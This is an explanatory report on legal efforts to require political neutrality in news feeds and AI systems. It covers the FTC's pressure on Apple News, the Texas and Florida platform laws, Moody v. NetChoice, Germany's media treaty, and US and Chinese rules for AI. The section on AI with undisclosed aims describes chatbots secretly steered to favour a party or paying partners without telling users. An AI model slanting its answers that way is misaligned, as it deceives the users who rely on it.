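According to the FTC, Ferguson gave three grounds on which favouring a viewpoint in a news feed might be illegal. The practice might contradict the company's terms of service. It might contradict consumers' reasonable expectations, which would make failing to disclose it a material omission. Or it might be unfair. Bloomberg Law's *Apple CEO Tim Cook Questioned by FTC Chair Over News Curation* (2026) reports that he asked Cook to review Apple's terms and to "take corrective action swiftly" if the app's selection did not match them.

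The terms of service are a weak basis for a penalty. Ars Technica's *Trump FTC wants Apple News to promote more Fox News* (2026) points out that Ferguson cited no provision that Apple might have broken. Gilman read the terms and found no assurance of political neutrality. They do contain a disclaimer, in capital letters, that Apple does not promise "specific results".

To prove a material omission, the FTC would have to show that users expect political balance from Apple News. Some may well expect it, since the label "Top Stories" suggests that editors choose stories by importance. But the FTC's own precedent is an obstacle. In a case about tractors that could spray hot fuel, the Commission's staff argued that merely selling a product implies it is reasonably safe. The Commission refused to treat silence alone as deception, because the concept would expand "virtually without limits", and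 relied on unfairness instead. Moriarty (2026), a former FTC adviser, describes the case in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*.

Unfairness is no easier to prove against Apple. Its news app carries Fox News, which users can choose to follow. In a later letter, the MRC's president, David Bozell, argued that Apple installs the app on every iPhone and that its devices often override users' attempts to set a different preferred news app. If that is true, the app is harder to avoid, but iPhone owners can still read any conservative site directly.

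Ferguson accepted that the FTC is "not the speech police" and cannot tell Apple which stories to choose. But he argued that the constitutional protection of speech has never covered false claims to consumers, and that general principle is sound. He cited a case in which the FTC stopped the juice company POM Wonderful from advertising unproven health benefits. Gilman agrees that fraud is not protected, but replies that POM had made specific claims in advertisements, while Ferguson identified no such claim by Apple. Gilman thinks a case could succeed if a company's choice of content differed sharply from a specific promise in its marketing.

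Bozell's later request for a formal investigation does name specific statements, according to Fox News. Apple had said that users can block publications and that publishers can apply to join the app. The MRC says that blocking does not work and that its own site, NewsBusters, could not get considered. Apple's statements are much easier to check than a general expectation of balance. But Apple explains that blocking does not affect the sections its editors choose, and neither statement is a promise of neutrality. If the FTC won on either point, Apple could correct the wording and keep choosing the same stories.

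Google would be a better test case for the theory, because it does say that political leanings play no part in its search rankings. An audit showing that its results lean one way would not prove the statement false, since ranking pages by links and clicks can favour one side even if no rule considers politics. The FTC would need evidence such as an internal instruction to take politics into account, or a test in which changing only a page's political label changed its ranking.

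Apple did not answer Ferguson's letter publicly. Two days after the letter, a story from a right-leaning outlet appeared in the morning top 20 for the first time since early November. NewsBusters' *Apple News After Viral MRC Study, Ups Right-Leaning Outlets Inclusion* (2026) counted eight such stories among the 530 from rated outlets in February, seven of them from Fox News. The timing suggests that Apple reacted, but with so few stories it may be a coincidence. The MRC's September count still put left-leaning outlets at 67%, according to Fox News' *Apple News ‘even more politically lopsided’ under new CEO John Ternus* (2026).

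The FTC does not appear to have brought a case. On 2 December 2026, Bozell was still urging Ferguson to investigate (Cornelio, 2026, *MRC President David Bozell Urges FTC Chairman to Investigate Apple News*).

### AI systems with undisclosed aims

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on what it calls the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. According to the law firm Steptoe, the FTC reasons that AI companies market their systems as tools for solving problems, and so tell users, explicitly or implicitly, that the systems aim to give the best answer they reasonably can. The FTC says users rely on this, citing one developer's finding that people accept answers without further checking more than 90% of the time. It concludes that a company misleads users if it deliberately steers answers towards some other aim without telling them.

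The proposal covers deliberate design choices, not ordinary mistakes. The FTC might object if a company secretly trained its chatbot to present one party's record more favourably. If imperfect technology leads the chatbot to invent a quotation from a senator, the FTC does not object unless the company lied about how often this happens.

A company can build a progressive or a conservative chatbot and avoid liability by disclosing that aim to users. Arnold & Porter explain that the notice would have to be prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect. A sentence buried in the terms of service would not be enough, and later advertising that promised the most accurate answers could undo even a clear notice. The FTC has given little guidance on what wording would suffice.

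Moriarty stresses that the theory applies to what companies say about their AI systems, not to what the systems write. But he notes that the FTC reads a promise of ideology-free answers into nearly all AI marketing, which brings the agency close to the argument about silence that it rejected in the tractor case. The same reasoning could also have unintended effects. If users reasonably expect a chatbot to recommend the best product for them, a company whose chatbot favoured paying partners would have to disclose that too.

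In *The Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), the advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation ask the FTC to withdraw its proposed policy statement. They argue that no unaltered model exists for a company to return to, because developers must choose which answers to reward before a model is useful. They also imagine the FTC telling newspapers that, because readers expect the truth, they must change their editorial practices or print a permanent disclaimer.

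Both objections are strong against a duty based on implied promises, but weaker where a company has made an explicit promise. If a developer advertised that its chatbot treats all parties alike and secretly instructed it never to criticise one of them, the FTC could prove the claim false without defining a neutral model, just as it could prove that a newspaper had lied in its advertisements about who owned it.

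Arnold & Porter expect that the FTC could answer the constitutional objections by saying that it targets misleading commercial statements and leaves editorial judgement alone. The FTC's examples make that answer less convincing, because they warn about developers who correct supposed "historical injustices" or pursue "so-called 'equity'", both concerns of the left.

### Can the FTC override state law?

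President Trump ordered the FTC in December 2025 to explain when federal deception law overrides state laws that change an AI model's "truthful outputs". The FTC's main example is Colorado's AI law. Inside Privacy (2026) reports that the FTC is concerned the law may hold AI companies liable for discrimination by customers who use their products.

Suppose a developer sells software that ranks job applicants and adjusts the scores so that its customers comply with Colorado's law. The FTC argues that the developer deceives employers if it does not mention the adjustment, because they expect the software's best prediction. It also argues that complying with state law is no defence, and that federal law overrides state law where the two conflict.

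But the developer could obey both laws by telling employers about the adjustment. Moriarty concludes that this leaves the FTC with a weaker argument, that the state law is an obstacle to the purposes of federal law. He notes that Ferguson himself called this doctrine "incoherent" when he was Virginia's solicitor general. Colorado also replaced its original law in May 2026, before the FTC published its proposal. According to Moriarty, the new version measures bias against existing civil rights law, which makes it harder to describe as a demand for ideological answers.

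The FTC does not appear to have finalised the statement. Its two commissioners voted for the proposal, and the public could comment until 31 July. The official record of the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still listed it as proposed at the end of August, and no report of a final version had appeared by early December. Adoption would change less than the wording suggests, because a policy statement is normally the least binding guidance an agency can give, according to the law firm BCLP (2026). The FTC would still have to prove deception in each case, and a court would decide whether federal law overrode any state law.

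### The censorship inquiry and the advertising agencies

Before the letter to Apple and the AI proposal, the FTC had begun a broader inquiry in February 2025 by asking the public for evidence of "technology platform censorship". Gilman explains that the FTC treated content moderation as a possible breach of both consumer protection and competition law. The consumer protection theory resembles the one against Apple, in that a platform might have deceived its users if it broke its own published rules when removing or demoting posts.

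The FTC's clearest results have come from competition law. In April 2026 it accused the advertising agencies WPP, Publicis and Dentsu of agreeing on common "brand safety" standards that kept advertising money away from sites with disfavoured political views. Eight states joined the case, according to the law firm Proskauer. Campaign Asia's *FTC settles alleged boycott and ‘unlawful collusion’ between WPP, Publicis and Dentsu* reports that the agencies settled without admitting wrongdoing and accepted limits on such agreements and on lists of excluded sites. A separate lawsuit that accused advertisers of an illegal boycott had been dismissed a month earlier, so a court might not have accepted the FTC's claims. The FTC has since made the orders final and reached a similar settlement with another agency, Havas.

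These settlements do little to support a case against a single company's ranking. The alleged offence was an agreement between competitors, which can be illegal even if nobody promised neutrality. Apple's editors make no such agreement when they choose stories for Apple's own app.

### Who chooses the targets?

A law against false claims applies equally to the left and the right, but officials decide whom to investigate. The FTC's actions on political bias described here all concern either alleged harm to conservatives or AI that is supposedly progressive. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, Ferguson also warned Google's parent company, Alphabet, about reports that Gmail's spam filter caught Republican fundraising emails but not Democratic ones.

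The Apple letter has an especially political history. MRC Free Speech America (2026), the MRC's campaign arm, says the letter came after President Trump reshared a newspaper report on the Apple count. Tani reports that the FTC was already drafting a letter when he did so, so the president's post may not have prompted it. Still, the FTC relied on a count by a group that campaigns for one side. AllSides had also found larger gaps between left and right at Yahoo News, Bing News and Google News than at Apple News. In 2023, Bing News took 83% of its articles from outlets on the left and none from outlets on the right.

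Moriarty sees a further inconsistency, because Ferguson had earlier opposed taking action over Snapchat's chatbot. Several states accused Snapchat's owner of falsely claiming that the chatbot was safe for children, which looks like a much simpler deception case than one about ideology. But the FTC's complaint is not public, and Ferguson may have had a good legal reason to oppose it.

Ferguson responds to the charge of partisanship by saying that the FTC only holds companies to their own claims. This is convincing when a company has made a clear promise, but much less so when the FTC decides for itself what users expect, because officials can then find an implied promise whenever they dislike the result. The three advocacy groups warn that a future Commission could use the same power against AI answers on climate science or vaccines.

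The FTC could limit that discretion by publishing, before it names a company, which statements it treats as claims of neutrality, how it measures exposure and against which baseline, and who rates the outlets. For Apple News, it could report the result with the *Wall Street Journal* counted both ways. Companies could then check their own claims, and critics could see whether the FTC had changed its method to suit a target.

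To choose cases even-handedly, the FTC could examine every news aggregator or feed above a certain size. That would include X and TikTok, whose feeds favoured Republican content in several tests from 2024. If their owners advertised neutrality, the FTC would have to put the same questions to them as to Apple. Having commissioners from the other party would also help. The Commission currently has none, so, as Moriarty points out, nobody inside it can criticise its choices or confirm that they were reasonable.

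Courts are the strongest check, though they can be slow. Techdirt, a persistent critic of Ferguson, reports that a federal court ruled in May 2026 that an FTC investigation of a transgender health nonprofit violated the First Amendment. The FTC still sued the nonprofit the following month.

A dispute over a warning letter may never reach court. Gilman notes that in 2024 the Supreme Court made it hard to challenge informal government pressure on platforms in one case, but was less forgiving of pressure through official "guidance letters" in another. Apple could presumably rely on the second ruling if it sued. But its news app earns little by Apple's standards, and adding a few Fox News stories costs less than a dispute with the government. Tani reports that Apple has given way before, letting the *Daily Mail* into its British service after the newspaper complained to regulators there.

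## Can a law require political neutrality?

For almost four decades, US radio and television stations had to air contrasting views on controversial issues. In 2021 Texas and Florida passed laws to stop social media platforms from favouring one political side, but courts have blocked the main provisions of both. The Supreme Court indicated in 2024 that a state may not rebalance a curated feed simply because it wants a different mix of views. Germany has a narrower rule against discrimination towards journalistic content. The US government sets neutrality terms for AI systems it buys.

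### The fairness doctrine

In 1949 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses US broadcasters, adopted what became known as the fairness doctrine. A station had to cover controversial issues of public importance and air contrasting views on them. It did not have to give each side equal time or put both sides in the same programme. The station chose the issues and the speakers, and the FCC objected only if those choices were unreasonable. A separate law, which still applies, requires a station that gives or sells airtime to one candidate to offer rivals an equal opportunity, with exceptions for news coverage.

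Suppose a station broadcast ten programmes against a new dam and none in favour. A listener could complain to the FCC, and the station could probably settle the matter by interviewing a supporter of the dam. The complaint was easy to check because everyone heard the same programmes, but nobody could check a personalised feed that way, since each user sees a different one.

The fairness doctrine reached the Supreme Court after a Pennsylvania radio station broadcast an attack on the journalist Fred Cook in 1964 and refused to give him free time to reply. In *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), the Court ruled for the FCC. It reasoned that more people wanted to broadcast than there were frequencies, so the government had to choose who got a licence and could require licence holders to share their airtime. Newspapers don't need a frequency, and in 1974 the Court struck down a Florida law that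 gave candidates a right to reply to attacks in the press.

By 1985 the FCC had turned against the fairness doctrine. It concluded that cable television and new stations had weakened the argument that scarce frequencies justified the rule, and that stations were avoiding controversial subjects because covering one could bring complaints. Congress voted in 1987 to write the doctrine into law, but President Reagan vetoed the bill, and the FCC stopped enforcing the doctrine that August.

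The scarcity argument does not apply well to social media. A platform needs no licence to use a public resource, and one person's post does not stop another person from posting. Space at the top of a feed is scarce, but so is space on a newspaper's front page, which the government may not allocate. Texas and Florida therefore relied on a different argument.

### What the Texas law demands

The Texas law, HB 20, forbids large platforms to "censor" users or posts because of their viewpoint or because the user is in Texas. It regulates how platforms rank posts as well as whether they remove them. NetChoice and CCIA's *Second Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), filed by two technology trade associations, quotes the law's definition of censoring, which includes banning a user, removing a post, "de-boosting" it or denying it "equal access or visibility".

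The law applies to platforms with more than 50 million monthly users in the United States. It exempts internet providers, email services and sites where users' posts are incidental to other content, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. NetChoice and CCIA believe it covers Facebook, Instagram, Nextdoor, Pinterest, Reddit, Tumblr, X and YouTube. Google's search engine probably falls outside the law because people do not use it mainly to post messages to one another.

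Texas officials passed HB 20 because they thought feeds were biased against conservatives, but its text protects every viewpoint. A Democrat in Texas who believed that X had demoted her posts for criticising Elon Musk's politics could rely on it too.

Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *NetChoice v. Paxton* points out that HB 20 does not define "viewpoint". The law would clearly forbid a rule that demoted every post against abortion. It is much less clear whether the law would forbid a platform from demoting posts that users are likely to report, if users report one side's posts more often. The platform would say that it was responding to the reports, and the author of a demoted post would say that users reported it because of its viewpoint.

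A court would presumably read "equal visibility" narrowly, as a ban on lowering a post because of its viewpoint. The phrase cannot require equal positions, since one post has to come first. A platform could make two posts equally visible on average by ordering them at random, but it would then have to ignore which one the user would rather read.

Even that narrower ban would affect much more than party politics. Praising a terrorist attack and condemning it are opposing viewpoints, so a platform that removed the praise might also have to remove the condemnation, unless one of the law's exceptions for unlawful or threatening content applied. The simplest way to comply would be to demote the whole subject. The FCC saw broadcasters respond to the fairness doctrine in much the same way.

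### What the Florida law demands

Florida's SB 7072 imposes many separate duties. The table lists some of them, along with the Eleventh Circuit's preliminary view of each in 2022. The Eleventh Circuit is the federal appeals court for Florida, and the Supreme Court later set its ruling aside.

| Subject | Duty | Eleventh Circuit's view in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates' accounts | Do not ban candidates | Probably unconstitutional |
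| Posts by or about candidates | Do not prioritise or hide them | Probably unconstitutional |
| Media outlets | Do not censor "journalistic enterprises" | Probably unconstitutional |
| Moderation | Apply the platform's standards consistently | Probably unconstitutional |
| Choice of feed | Let users opt out of ranking algorithms | Probably unconstitutional |
| Removals and demotions | Explain each decision to the user | Probably unconstitutional |
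| Standards and view counts | Disclose them | Probably constitutional |

The duties to explain demotions and to offer another feed resemble those in the DSA. The Eleventh Circuit's ruling suggests that even these lighter duties could be hard to impose in the United States.

Florida's social media law fines companies up to $250,000 a day for banning a candidate, according to ITPro's *Judge blocks Florida's social media law*. The original law exempted any company that owned a large theme park in Florida, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida's *Preliminary Injunction* (2021) noted. Florida repealed that exemption in 2022, during a dispute with Disney.

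### Are platforms common carriers?

Texas argued that large platforms resemble common carriers, businesses such as railways and telephone companies that must serve all customers on equal terms. A telephone company cannot disconnect a caller for supporting a particular party. Platforms also invite everyone to join, and a few have so many users that a banned politician cannot easily reach the same audience elsewhere. Under Section 230, a federal law, platforms are generally not liable for what users post, and the states took this as evidence that the posts are not the platforms' own speech.

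The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, largely accepted this in 2022. It compared platforms to "indispensable conduits for transporting information" and held that their moderation was not protected speech, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *NetChoice LLC v. Paxton*. Four months earlier, the Eleventh Circuit had found that platforms are not common carriers and that the First Amendment protects their moderation, according to the Clearinghouse's *NetChoice v. Moody*.

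The analogy to telephone companies is more persuasive for accounts than for feeds. Letting a candidate keep an account is a little like keeping a telephone line connected, but a platform also has to choose which posts a user sees first, and a telephone company makes no such choice about calls. A law requiring platforms to carry everyone's posts would not specify how to order them.

Unlike telephone companies, platforms also have rules about lawful content. Facebook, for example, restricts hate speech and bullying, and users know this when they join. The states could answer that the law can impose common-carrier duties on unwilling businesses. But a state cannot remove a company's free speech rights just by calling it a common carrier, so it would still have to show that ranking posts is not speech.

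### What the Supreme Court decided

The Supreme Court decided both cases together on 1 July 2024 in *Moody v. NetChoice*. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, reasoned that a company expresses itself when it compiles other people's speech into its own product, as a newspaper does when it chooses which letters to print. Facebook and YouTube do the same when they use their content standards to decide what their main feeds show and in what order.

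The Court treated Texas's purpose in HB 20, changing the mix of lawful opinions in private companies' feeds, as a serious problem. In the passage that NetChoice and CCIA quote, it wrote that it is not the government's job to decide "what counts as the right balance" between private speakers. Even if every audit of Facebook had found a large skew against conservatives, that evidence would therefore not be enough to justify the law.

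First Amendment protection does not rule out all regulation. In 1997 the Court upheld a law that required cable companies to carry local television stations, even though it accepted that choosing channels is expressive. The government aimed to preserve free local television for people without cable, not to correct the political balance of cable programming.

The Court nevertheless did not strike down either state's law. NetChoice and CCIA had brought a facial challenge, seeking to block each law in all its applications. They therefore had to show that the unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. The lower courts had considered mainly Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage, but the laws might also cover private messages, payment services or online marketplaces, where a ban on political discrimination could interfere much less with a company's speech.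 If Texas barred a payment company from refusing transfers because of a customer's politics, the company would have difficulty arguing that its list of transfers was an editorial product.

The Court therefore set aside both appeals court rulings and told the lower courts to work out everything the laws cover. But Kagan wrote for the Court that Texas was "not likely to succeed" in enforcing its law against the main feeds, as quoted in *Rebuked by the Supreme Court, Fifth Circuit Now Is Making Life Rough* (Calvert, 2024).

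### Feeds that only follow behaviour

In a footnote, the Court left open how the First Amendment applies to feeds that "respond solely to how users act online", without applying the platform's own content standards. An example would be a feed that ranks videos only by how long similar users watched them. Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in a separate opinion that such technology might weaken the connection between a ranking and any human being's right to speak.

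Few large feeds seem to fit that description. X ranks posts mostly by predicted reactions, but it also limits the reach of some borderline posts, which is a judgement about content. A platform that wanted constitutional protection could presumably apply its own content standards to its feed. *Moody* might give companies a reason to intervene more, because a company that makes no judgements about content has a weaker claim to be speaking.

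The exception would also be an odd basis for a neutrality law, because it would give a state the most power over the feeds in which deliberate favouritism is least likely. If a feed responds only to users' behaviour, a political skew in it comes from what users do, not from an owner who wants to help one side.

States may find it easier to regulate such feeds for other reasons. On 14 October 2026 the Eleventh Circuit let Florida enforce a different law, which bans social media accounts for children under 14 and requires parental consent at 14 and 15. *Florida wins key ruling allowing it to enforce a law that targets* (White, 2026) reports that the judges thought this law was probably neutral about content and served an important interest in protecting minors from addiction. The law applies only to platforms that combine algorithms with certain addictive features, whatever views their users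 post. By the same logic, a state might be able to require a chronological option to reduce compulsive use, but it would have to show that this was its real purpose.

### The Florida order of June 2026

In Florida, both sides asked Judge Robert Hinkle to decide the case without a trial. He refused on 18 June 2026, but in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida's *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (2026), he rejected the state's main argument and questioned whether anyone could comply with part of SB 7072.

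Florida had argued that the First Amendment does not apply because algorithms, not people, decide what users see. Hinkle replied that people write the standards, build them into the algorithms and keep much content off the platforms. Six platforms had shown that their standards play a significant role in their feeds. He therefore concluded that the First Amendment applies to "mixed curation", in which human judgement and predictions about users both shape the result. He added that platforms that mainly show people whatever keeps them engaged might have to accept more regulation than other speakers.

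SB 7072 forbids platforms to use "post-prioritization" for posts by or about candidates. It defines the term as placing content "ahead of, below, or in a more or less prominent position than" other content. Hinkle concluded in the order that obeying this rule is "literally impossible" unless a platform shuts down completely. If a feed contains a candidate's post and a recipe, one has to come first, and the platform breaks the rule whether it puts the candidate's post above the recipe or below it.

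Florida answered that the provision requires chronological order. Hinkle noted that no Florida court has read it that way. The only other reading he could think of was that all candidates' posts must go to the top, and he doubted that lawmakers meant that. Campaigns could then flood every user's feed.

Requiring chronological order would also be complicated. Suppose a candidate posts at 9:00 and again at 11:00, and the feed ranks everything else by predicted interest. If the rule only requires the candidate's posts to be in order relative to each other, the platform could put both at the bottom. If it requires them to be in order relative to every other post, the whole feed has to be chronological. The provision also covers posts about candidates, which could be a large share of all political posts in October of an election year. It exempts paid placement, so a wealthy campaign could still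 buy a better position.

Hinkle was also sceptical of the duty to apply standards consistently. SB 7072 requires platforms to treat candidates and media outlets better than the platforms' own standards require, which is inconsistent. A platform could face severe penalties if a jury later decided that it had treated two similar posts differently. He also thought the duty conflicted with Florida's claim that algorithms make all the decisions, since a program that applies the same instructions to every post is hard to call inconsistent.

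He wrote that the two provisions were probably too vague, at least for some platforms, but he left that question for trial because the rest of the case would be tried on nearly the same evidence.

### Where the two cases stand

Washington County News' *Tech law fight continues into 2026* reported that the Florida trial was set for 8 September 2026 and that Hinkle would decide it without a jury. No decision appears to have come out by early December, and it is unclear whether the trial took place as planned. Until the June order, both sides were still complying with the part of the 2021 injunction that the Eleventh Circuit had approved, and nothing suggests this has changed.

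The Texas case is moving more slowly. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit sent it back to the trial court to develop a detailed factual record. Calvert reports that NetChoice must show how HB 20 burdens every covered company on "each and every one of its covered services". In January 2025, according to CCIA's *Litigation to Protect Online Speech*, NetChoice and CCIA added a narrower claim about their members' own websites, which they could win even if HB 20 is constitutional in other settings. In August they asked the judge to decide what HB 20 covers before the two sides exchange evidence. The Clearinghouse described the case as ongoing at the end of November 2025, and no final ruling appears to have followed.

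The Fifth Circuit also wants to know how each service's algorithms work, because that could affect whether their output counts as speech. If the companies have to disclose this, the Texas case could produce better evidence about political ranking than any outside audit has, although the court might keep much of it confidential.

### Germany's ban on discriminating against journalism

Germany's Interstate Media Treaty, an agreement among its sixteen states, took effect in November 2020. It covers search engines, social networks and similar services with more than a million monthly users in Germany. Section 93 requires them to explain publicly, in language users can understand, the main criteria they use to select and present content, how they weight these criteria, and how their algorithms work.

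Section 94 applies to services with an especially strong influence on how visible journalistic content is. They may discriminate against such content in neither of two ways:

- A service may not systematically depart from its published criteria, to help or harm a particular outlet, without an objective reason.
- It may not use criteria that systematically and unfairly hinder journalistic outlets, directly or indirectly.

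Suppose a search engine announces that it ranks news by relevance and freshness, but an internal rule moves one conservative magazine down five places. The internal rule would breach the first ban, and the authority would not have to decide how much exposure conservative magazines deserve. If the magazine ranked low only because it published old stories, the search engine would have an objective reason for the ranking.

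The treaty solves part of the baseline problem by holding each company to its own criteria, much as the FTC can hold a company to its advertising. It goes further than US law because its second ban covers unfair rules even when a company announces them openly. But deciding which criteria are unfair brings back some of the disagreement that the first ban avoids. The treaty also does little for parties, candidates and ordinary users, because their posts usually are not journalism.

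The affected outlet generally has to complain to a state media authority, which can act without a complaint only in obvious cases. An outlet that does not know why its traffic fell may never complain.

The best-known case concerned health information rather than party politics. In 2020 Google began displaying information from the German health ministry's website in prominent boxes beside its search results, and the media authority for Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein opened proceedings. NetDoktor, a commercial health site, sued under competition law, and a Munich court stopped the arrangement in February 2021. The case shows that favouring one publisher can be fairly easy to prove when the favoured results have their own box, but a small demotion within an ordinary ranking would be much harder to detect.

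EU law may also limit the treaty. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a member state generally cannot impose broad obligations on online services established in another member state. Google, Meta, TikTok and X, which run their EU business from Ireland, could therefore argue that Germany cannot apply such rules to them.

### Legal immunity for certified neutrality

In 2019 the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed the Ending Support for Internet Censorship Act, under which the largest platforms would keep their Section 230 immunity only if the FTC certified, by a supermajority vote, that their moderation was not politically biased. Companies would have to prove this with "clear and convincing" evidence and reapply every two years. Congress did not pass the bill.

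The bill defined bias partly by intent and partly by results. Subject to some exceptions, moderation would count as biased if it disproportionately restricted or promoted a party, candidate or viewpoint, but the bill set no baseline for judging what was disproportionate. The *Nature* study of account suspensions found that Twitter suspended users who had shared a pro-Trump hashtag far more often than those who had shared a pro-Biden one. Twitter could therefore have failed the results test even if it had treated every violation alike.

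Denying a platform immunity could also have given it a reason to remove more political accusations, the opposite of what Hawley wanted, because it could then be liable for defamatory posts. Companies would also have had to satisfy commissioners whom the president appoints, and the threat of losing immunity might have influenced how companies ranked content even without a formal decision. The First Amendment would probably have been an obstacle too, because the government generally cannot make a legal benefit depend on giving up protected speech.

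### Neutral AI for government agencies

The US government has more freedom when it buys a product than when it regulates one. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that sets two conditions for the large language models agencies buy. The models should be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they should be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers should not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to write these conditions into contracts.

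A supplier can help show that it complies by disclosing its instructions to the model and its test results. An agency could also run its own tests, such as asking the model to summarize a Republican tax bill and a matching Democratic one, then checking whether it adds criticism to only one. The test depends on choosing fair pairs, but the agency can repeat it and end the contract if the model fails.

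The order is less neutral than it sounds, because its main example of ideological bias is diversity, equity and inclusion, and it gives no comparable example from the right. A supplier might conclude that answers that annoy conservatives are riskier than those that annoy liberals, and adjust its model to avoid them. If the supplier sells the same model to everyone, the public would get the adjusted version too, even though the order does not regulate public chatbots, feeds or search engines.

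### China prescribes a direction

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, openly favour certain content. Platforms must uphold "mainstream values" and prominently display content that reflects them, such as on home pages and lists of trending searches. Rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023 also require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that encourages the overthrow of the political system.

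Chinese regulators avoid the dispute about baselines because the state decides which views should be most prominent. An official can check a list of trending topics against that standard without measuring each side's exposure. The same rules give users rights similar to those in EU law, including a way to turn off personalised recommendations. But even for users who turn them off, the platform must still promote approved content on the home page.

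### Which rules could work?

The laws apply different ideas of neutrality, and some are much easier to test than others.

| Rule | Closest standard of neutrality | Can a regulator test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness doctrine | Diversity of viewpoints for each audience | Yes for a broadcast, hardly for personalised feeds |
| Texas's HB 20 | Equal treatment whatever the viewpoint | Only for clear cases, such as a rule that names a viewpoint |
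| Florida's rule on candidates' posts | A chronological feed, on the state's own reading | Not as written |
| German treaty | Equal application of published criteria | Yes, with access to internal records |
| Hawley's certification bill | No intended bias and no disproportionate results | Not without a baseline |
| US rules for buying AI | No hidden partisan instructions | Partly, through disclosure and paired questions |

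A law that required each party to receive a certain share of exposure would be the hardest to justify. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to divide exposure equally or by votes, posts or audience interest, and the parties that made the choice would benefit from it. In the United States, *Moody* makes such a law very unlikely to survive a court challenge if it applies to the main feeds of companies with their own content standards.

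A law requiring purely chronological feeds for everyone would be clear enough to enforce, but it would override many users' preferences. Judging by the 2023 experiment on X, it would also change the political balance only slightly.

The most workable law would be a narrow mandate like the first part of Germany's Section 94. A platform would have to publish its ranking criteria, keep records of changes, and face a penalty if it secretly departed from those criteria to help or harm a political side. A regulator could prove a breach by finding an internal instruction, or by swapping party labels in tests of the live model and checking whether the rankings change. This would catch an owner who secretly boosts a favoured party, but not a political skew that results from giving replies heavy weight in the ranking.

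Even this narrow rule might fail in the United States if it applied to a platform that had not promised neutrality, because a company there may generally favour one side without saying so. If the company has promised neutrality, the FTC can act against much of the same conduct under its power over false claims. EU lawmakers could extend the German rule from journalism to parties and candidates and have the European Commission enforce it, which would avoid the dispute over national powers. They would still have to decide whether a platform may openly choose a side, as a newspaper can.
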